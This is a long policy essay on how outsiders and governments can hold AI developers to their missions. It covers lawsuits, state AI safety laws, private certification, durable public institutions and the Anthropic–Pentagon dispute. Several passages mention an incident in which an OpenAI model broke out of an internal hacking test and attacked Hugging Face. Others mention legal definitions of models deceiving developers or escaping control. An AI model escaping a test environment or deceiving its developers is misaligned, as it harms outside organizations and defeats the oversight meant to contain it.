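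Although both promises were easy to amend and had no obvious enforcer, Anthropic reported keeping its own. But better testing helps Anthropic sell its models, and keeping the promise didn't require the company to delay a model. OpenAI's promise to give a fifth of its 2023 computing power to research would have left it with less for products. Whether a promise is hard to amend and has an enforcer matters most when, as in OpenAI's case, the company must give up something it wants to keep it.

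OpenAI's duty to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of control passes all five tests. But it requires much less of OpenAI than a promise to pause would, because the attorney general has no veto.

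## Who outside the company can hold it to its mission?

Few outsiders have a legal right to enforce an AI developer's mission. Those who try mostly use laws written for other purposes, such as preventing insiders from taking a charity's assets for themselves or preventing companies from misleading customers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws aimed at AI developers that turn some voluntary safety policies into legal duties.

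| Who | Main legal grounds | What they can seek | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Directors' duties; securities law | Damages, sometimes court orders | Directors have wide discretion |
| Donors | Charitable trust | Money returned to the charity | Proving a trust exists, and suing in time |
| State attorneys general | Charity law; consumer protection | Court orders and penalties | Few powers over a mission outside a charity |
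| Regulators | AI statutes; consumer protection | Documents, fines, sometimes a model's withdrawal | Developers write many of the rules |
| Members of the public | Injury, nuisance, unfair competition | Damages or court orders | Showing harm to themselves |

### Shareholders and false statements

Shareholders with enough stock can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance competing interests as the law requires, but Delaware law strongly protects the directors. Once a company sells shares to the public, buyers can also sue under securities law if its prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors. They can generally recover losses the statement caused without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

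Imagine that a developer sells shares at $80 after stating that it completes a safety review before training any model. The statement turns out to be false and the price falls to $60. Someone who bought 1,000 shares could claim up to:

1,000 × ($80 − $60) = $20,000

This gives executives a reason to describe their safety work accurately. But the money would go to investors, not to anyone the model had harmed, and a developer could avoid the problem by promising less. A general aim of benefiting humanity would be hard to prove false.

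### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it spends their money unless they reserved that right. Elon Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, sued in August 2024, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust. Such a trust would have required OpenAI to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for.

Musk claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken that trust by building a business that abandoned the nonprofit's mission, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

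OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company and stopped funding it when they refused. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI.

In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the company's for-profit structure unwound, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports. He also wanted Altman off the board, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, 2026).

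The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least wasn't clear to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 on terms that he said removed the limits on investors' profits.

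Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to settle this herself because the two sides disagreed about the facts. She put the question to a nine-person advisory jury, whose verdict she could reject. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft.

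The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only questions about the deadline. The jurors didn't decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether OpenAI's current structure serves its mission. So William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, went too far when he said they had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts".

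Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His case is difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported this one.

A deadline of this kind is poorly suited to mission drift. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little damage to show, because the nonprofit was still in charge and investors' profits were capped, but by the time the harm was obvious, the deadline might have passed. Without a deadline, though, someone could sue to dismantle a company years after employees and investors had built their plans around it. Officials who review each change as it happens can avoid both problems, which is one reason to prefer an attorney general to a donor.

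### State attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their power over charities to obtain OpenAI's 2025 commitments. No charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, so attorneys general have much less to supervise at those companies.

Consumer protection law generally lets a state act against a company that misleads its customers, whatever the company's legal form. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face break-in on August 3, 2026, saying that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, including any staff complaints about safeguards, and to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced cyberattacks. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers, about two months before it fired three safety researchers.

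The August letter only made demands. On October 14, eight states, including six that had signed the letter, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states seek penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

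The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they weren't. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states call several of the company's public commitments a façade, including its nonprofit status and its pledge of computing power for safety research. When OpenAI made that pledge, it wasn't obvious who could enforce it. A state can't necessarily force OpenAI to deliver the computing power it promised, but it can use the pledge as evidence that the company misled people.

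This approach could discourage companies from making public commitments, because the more a company promises, the more grounds prosecutors have for a case against it. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish fewer commitments, even if that left the public with less information and less protection.

Florida has asked for the broadest immediate order. It sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a county court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. It also wants minors in Florida kept off ChatGPT. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens, and philosophers often use the story to explain commitment devices.

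OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had added safeguards. It argued that rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The objection is fair because an order against OpenAI alone would send customers and researchers to its rivals. But OpenAI couldn't end a court-ordered pause on its own. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

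### The suit to halt advanced AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing their most advanced models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They also sued the OpenAI Foundation, which supervises OpenAI and is responsible for guarding its mission.

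The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
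- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or property. Much of their evidence comes from statements by the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly.

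Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if the practice they challenge cost them money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That may be enough, since the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

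Winning the case will be harder. Hacking is illegal, but no statute forbids a company from developing artificial general intelligence. The groups would have to persuade a judge that a future catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping an entire line of research now. A judge might accept the danger and still conclude that the decision belongs to a legislature.

The suit doesn't depend on any developer's mission, which is a strength. Meta and Google would face the same order as Anthropic, so none of them could gain by having promised less. But because the groups use executives' warnings, executives could learn to keep quiet.

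Developers also face legal risk if they slow down together. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report on a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that suit succeeds, a joint pause could be unlawful unless a government authorizes it.

People already harmed by a product are also filing more lawsuits. One group, Tech Justice Law, filed four against OpenAI in October, after about a dozen earlier suits. Such plaintiffs may win damages and may also force a company to release internal documents.

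### Laws that make safety policies binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses and how it manages risks from models it keeps inside the company. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Deletions like those xAI and Google made in 2025 would now require a public explanation. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these violations.

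New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

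The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they promised to. The 2025 code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act.

| Law | Who it covers | Main deadlines | Main penalty or check |
|---|---|---|---|
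| California SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Report critical incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Report critical incidents in 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
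| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | In force January 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act and code | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ calculations | Under the code, first incident reports in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Besides fining a developer, EU officials can demand information, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. These powers took effect in August 2026.

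A $1 million fine is small even for the smallest developer California or New York covers. For a company that earns $500 million a year, it comes to:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of yearly revenue

0.002 × 365 days × 24 hours ≈ 17.5 hours

The company would earn the fine back in less than a day. Anthropic reported contractual commitments of $70.7 billion a year, or $1 million about every seven minutes. In the earlier example of the risky model, no developer would give up $2 billion of revenue to avoid a fine of this size.

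The EU's maximum is more serious. Three percent of revenue is about 11 days of sales. Even so, the fine would match the $2 billion gain only if the developer earned about $67 billion a year:

$2 billion ÷ 0.03 ≈ $67 billion

A company that breaks these laws risks more than a single fine. A state can penalize several violations, and a court finding that the company ignored its own safety rules could help injured people and shareholders in other lawsuits. Business customers might also leave. These laws probably affect companies that care about their reputation most, and those companies are also the most likely to have behaved well without them.

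### Whose rules do these laws enforce?

The three state laws mostly require developers to disclose and follow rules they write themselves. California's law doesn't specify which dangerous abilities should stop a release. The state can penalize a developer for skipping outside testing if the developer's framework requires it before release, but has little to enforce if the framework says only that the developer "may" seek it.

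A law like SB 53 can therefore make developers' promises more reliable but also weaker. Before SB 53, a developer that missed a precise threshold it had set faced some embarrassment. Now it can be fined, which gives its lawyers a reason to replace numbers with words like "appropriate". A developer that keeps a separate document for legal compliance, as OpenAI does, could also argue that breaking a rule found only in its other framework doesn't break the law.

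SB 53's definitions also affect what companies must report. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in, the most notorious safety failure of the year, injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report it.

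Illinois's independent audits can show whether staff followed their company's framework. But if the audits check only compliance, a company with a weak framework will pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

The EU comes closest to setting a goal, because its law requires developers to reduce systemic risks. But developers who sign the code decide which risks are acceptable, although officials can challenge their decisions. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that hacked outside organizations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never released the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

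The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. The commission can act on deceptive claims about safety, but it has no general power to make a developer pursue a mission.

### Private certification or public regulation?

Some critics of direct regulation want private organizations to do much of the oversight of AI developers. Dean Ball, a technology policy researcher, makes a detailed proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private certifiers, each of which would publish safety standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part.

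A certified developer would receive a safe harbor, so people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model couldn't sue the developer for damages. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model. For example, if a model broke out of an internal test and attacked another company, as happened at Hugging Face, the victim could still sue.

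Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of AI. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. He notes that only about half of the money defendants pay in such cases goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the US program for vaccine injuries. He also compares AI to electricity and the telephone, since people swindled over the phone can't sue the phone company.

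The comparison between AI developers and electricity companies is only partly convincing. An electricity company can't tell whether a customer is running an oven or a counterfeiting press, but an AI developer can often see what a customer asks for and refuse. Developers already monitor for requests about biological weapons, and fear of liability is one reason to do it well.

In the example of the risky model, the threat of lawsuits would stop the developer only above a 10% chance of disaster, while society's limit is 0.4%. A good certifier could catch the risks in between. If the danger came from customers' misuse, the safe harbor would remove the threat of lawsuits, although releasing a model with a 10% chance of disaster would probably count as reckless and forfeit that protection. The exchange therefore looks attractive if the certifier is strict, but a lax one would give the developer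 legal protection and the public very little in return.

Competition could make certifiers lax, because developers would choose among them and could switch. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage investments the banks were selling. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end protection for all its clients. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency.

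But the penalty might be too harsh to use. If one certifier served three of the five largest developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits because of one client's disaster. Officials might hesitate to revoke it, and the certifier would know that. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct.

Supporters of direct public regulation can point out that a developer couldn't opt out of it. An agency could also block a release itself, and voters could punish the politicians who oversaw a bad release. Ball replies that a single regulator would adapt too slowly and that its rules would grow more complex. Investors may share that concern, since a slow approval process could cost a developer billions of dollars without making its model safer. But they might also prefer one predictable rule to different demands from 50 attorneys general.

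The two approaches can be combined. Illinois, for example, will require every large developer to have an independent auditor. A legislature could go further by setting a minimum safety standard and letting certifiers compete over how to test for it, but it would still have to decide which goals belong in that standard. Ball wants certification to cover physical injury and property damage, and would bar the commission from considering anything else unless lawmakers added matching legal protections. A developer could therefore meet every certification requirement even if its models eliminated millions of jobs or gave a few people enormous power.

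## How can governments pursue AI goals that outlast a government?

A legislature can set goals for every AI developer, but a later legislature can drop them. Some public institutions, most famously independent central banks, have kept the same aim through many changes of government. Bodies that speak for future generations have done less well. Most have little power, and Israel's parliament abolished one that had more power. The public institutes that test advanced AI are only a few years old, and the British and American ones have already changed direction.

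### Why elected governments discount the future

John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* builds on work by the philosophers Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries to explain why politicians neglect the future. Politicians may know too little about it, care too little about it, or work in institutions that reward them for ignoring it.

Elections are the most familiar of those institutions. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on testing AI systems and so prevent $5 billion of damage in 12 years. It faces an election every four years and has an even chance of winning each one. The chance that it will still be in office when the benefit arrives is:

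0.5³ = 12.5%

If ministers count only benefits they expect to take credit for, the program is worth:

12.5% × $5 billion ≈ $0.6 billion

They would therefore reject a program that returns five times its cost. This exaggerates the problem, because real ministers also care about their party, their reputation and sometimes their grandchildren. But future people can't vote, donate or protest, and today's voters find it hard to reward foresight. John and MacAskill cite the political scientist Alan Jacobs, who points out that voters can easily see how the economy has done but know little about how it will do.

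Jacobs (2016) notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democracies still differ a great deal in how much they invest in the future. His earlier book, *Governing for the long term* (2011), compared pension reforms in Britain, the US, Canada and Germany. He argues that governments invest when they feel fairly safe at the next election, expect the investment to pay off, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would bear the cost.

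Canada met those conditions in the late 1990s. Its federal and provincial governments raised pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003 and gave the money to an investment board that politicians don't run. Major changes to the plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population, so no federal government can undo the agreement alone.

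Long-term goals are harder to pursue for AI than for pensions because nobody can calculate the payoff. An actuary can use mortality tables to estimate how many Canadians will be 70 in 2040, but there are no comparable tables for the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe.

Rivalry between states makes long-term AI goals even harder to pursue. A country that slows its developers may lose tax revenue and military advantage to one that doesn't, and its leaders will see that loss long before they can see the benefit. Dictators face this pressure too, and an LSE article notes that short-termism affects policy in authoritarian states.

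### Wales, Finland and Israel

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to set well-being objectives and consider how their decisions will affect later generations. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who serves for seven years, can review their work and make recommendations. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow these recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to deal with the problem. The commissioner also reports regularly on what should improve, and in the *Future Generations Report 2025* asked politicians to set out a vision for the next 50 years as well as the next five.

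The Act's supporters often cite a motorway planned near Newport. The first commissioner opposed it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. But the road was also very expensive, so the government might have dropped it anyway.

In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the Future Generations Act's whole record and found mixed results, slow progress and low public awareness. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking. Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who helped scrutinize the original bill, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reports.

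The committee thought the commissioner's reviews worked well but found that an accounting rule stopped the office from saving money to pay for them. Welsh ministers fund the commissioner, whose job includes criticizing them. The committee proposed that the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner instead, and that the next government consider letting the commissioner go to court over decisions that break the Act's principles.

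Finland chose a gentler model when its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, which it made permanent in 2000. The committee's 17 members are MPs from different parties. Once each electoral term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee seldom handles bills and can't block them, so governments have little reason to attack it, but its influence is also hard to demonstrate.

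Israel gave its commissioner more power. From 2001 Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, could demand information from ministries and ask for time to comment on bills in a dozen policy areas. He had no formal veto, but near the end of a parliamentary session a delay could stop a bill from passing. Members of parliament complained about the cost and interference, appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law. Hungary created a strong commissioner in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office in 2012.

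John and MacAskill conclude from examples in Israel and Hungary that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to last, so reformers should start with bodies with softer powers. That is plausible, but their own example of a softer body, the US Office of Technology Assessment, weakens the argument. The Office had no power over legislation. It produced 750 studies for Congress, and 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey called its work useful or very useful, but Congress still closed it in 1995.

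### What central banks have that commissioners lack

An independent central bank is a commitment device against inflation. A government that sets interest rates itself is tempted to cut them before an election and deal with higher prices afterwards, whereas the bank's officials don't have to win elections.

Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve for up to 14 years, and a president needs a legal cause to remove one. The Federal Reserve pays its costs out of its own income, so Congress can't cut its funding through the annual budget. The Bank of England's independence is narrower, because the government sets the inflation target and the bank decides how to reach it. Voters can therefore dismiss the people who choose the goal.

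In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. Adam Posen, another economist, replied that countries where the public and the banks dislike inflation more choose both independence and low inflation. The same selection problem makes it hard to judge founders who hold extra votes.

Legal independence can also fail. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022. In the US, President Donald Trump tried to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in 2025. The Supreme Court has protected her for now, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

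| Institution | Main power | Who controls its money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh commissioner | Reviews and recommendations | Welsh ministers | Still working, mixed results |
| Finnish committee | Reports to parliament | Parliament | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israeli commissioner | Could demand information and delay bills | Parliament | Ended after five years |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Studies for Congress | Congress | Closed in 1995 |
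| Federal Reserve | Sets interest rates | The bank itself | Over a century old, under pressure |

A statute helps an institution survive only by requiring a vote to end it. Israel's commissioner was backed by a statute. An independent budget protects against less visible attacks, but neither the Welsh commissioner nor the Office of Technology Assessment had one.

An institution with a narrow mandate makes fewer enemies. A central bank mostly adjusts interest rates, whereas a commissioner for future generations can object to roads, farms, schools and hospitals. Inflation, which the bank is meant to control, is also a single number that anyone can check each month.

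Public support may matter most. If a government bullies its central bank, investors can sell its bonds within minutes, and voters notice when prices rise. By contrast, few people in Wales have heard of the Act. It has probably lasted partly because Labour, which passed it, led every Welsh government for the following decade, and it has yet to be tested under a government that dislikes it.

### Public AI institutes

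By these measures, the institutes that test advanced AI models are fragile. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute inside a government department in November 2023, without an act of parliament. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and research safeguards. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it can't stop a release.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on crime and national security and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. A government that tests a company's models while planning to use them has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company, but there is no sign that this incentive has held the institute back. In 2026 it published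 unflattering results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The US institute changed more sharply. The Biden administration created it in 2023 within the Commerce Department's standards agency. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes voluntary agreements with developers. But it also received new instructions to examine foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

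Neither change was obviously wrong. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and a focus on severe dangers may suit a small team better than a long list of worries. The problem is that ministers could change the mission just by announcing it. British ministers promised in 2024 to make their institute independent by law, but more than a year later they hadn't introduced the bill.

A more durable institute would have a legal duty to test the most capable models and publish the results, with funding fixed for perhaps ten years. It should probably leave release decisions to someone else, because an institute that only measures danger can make fewer enemies than one that can block billions of dollars of sales. It would not cover goals that no test can measure, such as keeping power from concentrating in a few hands.

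### Public computers and public models

Governments could also pursue their goals by owning part of the technology. The European Union plans "gigafactories", very large computing centers that public and private investors fund jointly. The European Commission announced up to five in 2025, for about €20 billion, and by November 2026 it planned seven, for about €30 billion. That is a serious commitment by European standards, but Anthropic alone has contracts to spend roughly twice as much in a single year.

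A publicly funded gigafactory gives Europe a say over who uses the machines, which could help universities and small companies that can't outbid American developers. But users could still train unsafe models on them unless the contract for using the machines includes safety conditions.

Switzerland has gone further and built a model. In September 2025, its two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, along with the data and methods behind it, so that anyone could inspect or adapt it. Apertus shows that a public body can produce a transparent model, but it was much less capable than the best commercial models and doesn't show that a public body could afford to compete with them.

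Several countries could share the cost. Many proposals cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. Its member states pay according to national income under a treaty from the 1950s, so it doesn't depend on any one government's budget. But CERN's yearly budget would cover only about a week of Anthropic's spending commitments, and particle physics has few military or commercial secrets for member states to dispute.

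In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stronger version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race that makes developers and governments afraid to slow down alone. But it would also give one institution extraordinary power, with no competitor to expose its mistakes, and the leading countries would have to hand over a technology they see as the key to beating each other.

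### One year to agree on a global framework

Guterres made a less ambitious request at a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026. He asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

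The next day he told the UN Security Council that two new bodies could help. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes them as a scientific panel, which gives every country the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue, in which every country has a voice.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for an AI risk framework within a year, but he can't make governments agree to one. The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes that his term finishes at the end of the year, long before his deadline. A year is also very short, since governments took more than three years to create an international atomic energy agency after President Eisenhower proposed one in December 1953.

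The US seems to prefer a different approach. In September, Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Even a signed treaty might not last. The US joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined and left again within about a decade. An AI treaty would be harder to abandon if leaving meant immediately losing benefits such as access to shared computing power or to other members' test results. The Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries in the interest of fairness. Such pools could also give members a reason to stay.

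### How China plans further ahead

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, and they publish AI goals more than a decade ahead. A 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for early laws, ethical rules and methods of assessing AI safety by 2025.

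A plan like this shows officials, banks and investors what the leadership wants, without telling each company what to make. Ministries then write narrower programs, and local governments compete to attract companies by offering money, land and computing power. The science ministry also gave particular companies national tasks, assigning self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent.

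In August 2025 China's State Council added targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't legally bind anyone, but companies that help meet such targets can expect support, and others may find it harder to get funding or approvals.

This system has given companies a steadier direction than Washington has. But a long-term plan is useful only if its goal is good, and it's much easier to count how many people use AI than to measure whether AI makes their lives better. Local officials who want promotion also have reason to back fashionable projects. A chip factory in Wuhan won official support for an investment of more than 100 billion yuan, then collapsed without producing chips commercially. DeepSeek, probably China's most famous AI developer, grew out of a private hedge fund that the planners hadn't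 chosen.

The greater danger is a bad plan that nobody can challenge. China limited most urban couples to one child for about 35 years, and kept the policy long after birth rates had fallen low enough to cause a shortage of workers. Elections push governments to focus on the short term, but they also let people stop a policy that is a mistake.

### When the state overrules a developer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the question of who should set the limits on military AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These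 limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and couldn't switch it off.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a clause. If it refused, he might declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without its limits on use. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

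Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

Hegseth appealed mainly to democracy, writing that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Lawfare reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" because it added rules to those Congress had passed. Michael also feared depending on the company during an operation. He said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception.

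Dario Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress wrote surveillance law before AI made it possible to watch so many people at once. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, according to DW. If so, the limits would have barely restricted it in practice, and the dispute was mostly over who had the right to set them.

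Two courts ruled differently. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge noted that the government's entire reasoning filled four pages, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that shapes its model's behavior through training can count as a risk even if it means well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor that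 openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case.

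The Pentagon is right that a company shouldn't choose the military's missions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares such a company to an aircraft maker deciding where its jets may fly. He adds that a future president might want to drop xAI if it refused to support civil rights enforcement. But this only justifies finding another supplier, not trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military.

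Anthropic's trust couldn't help here because it has no power over the state. The refusal also didn't stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. Rozenshtein argues that only legislation can produce limits that survive a change of supplier or president. O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposes that the government need Congress's approval before it begins the uses of AI most open to abuse, so it couldn't go ahead if Congress did nothing.

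### Should today's voters bind tomorrow's?

A serious objection to any measure that makes an institution last is that a rule strong enough to restrain a reckless future government will also restrain a wise one. If lawmakers had permanently defined dangerous AI in 2023 by the computing power used to train it, they might have missed later, smaller models that were just as capable. People in 2040 may also want different things from AI, and today's experts can only guess what.

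The objection applies most strongly to John and MacAskill's boldest idea, a second house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be citizens chosen by lottery, and no law could pass without their agreement. Decades later, officials would set the members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative. It would give members a reason to think ahead, but voters who disliked their decisions could not remove them.

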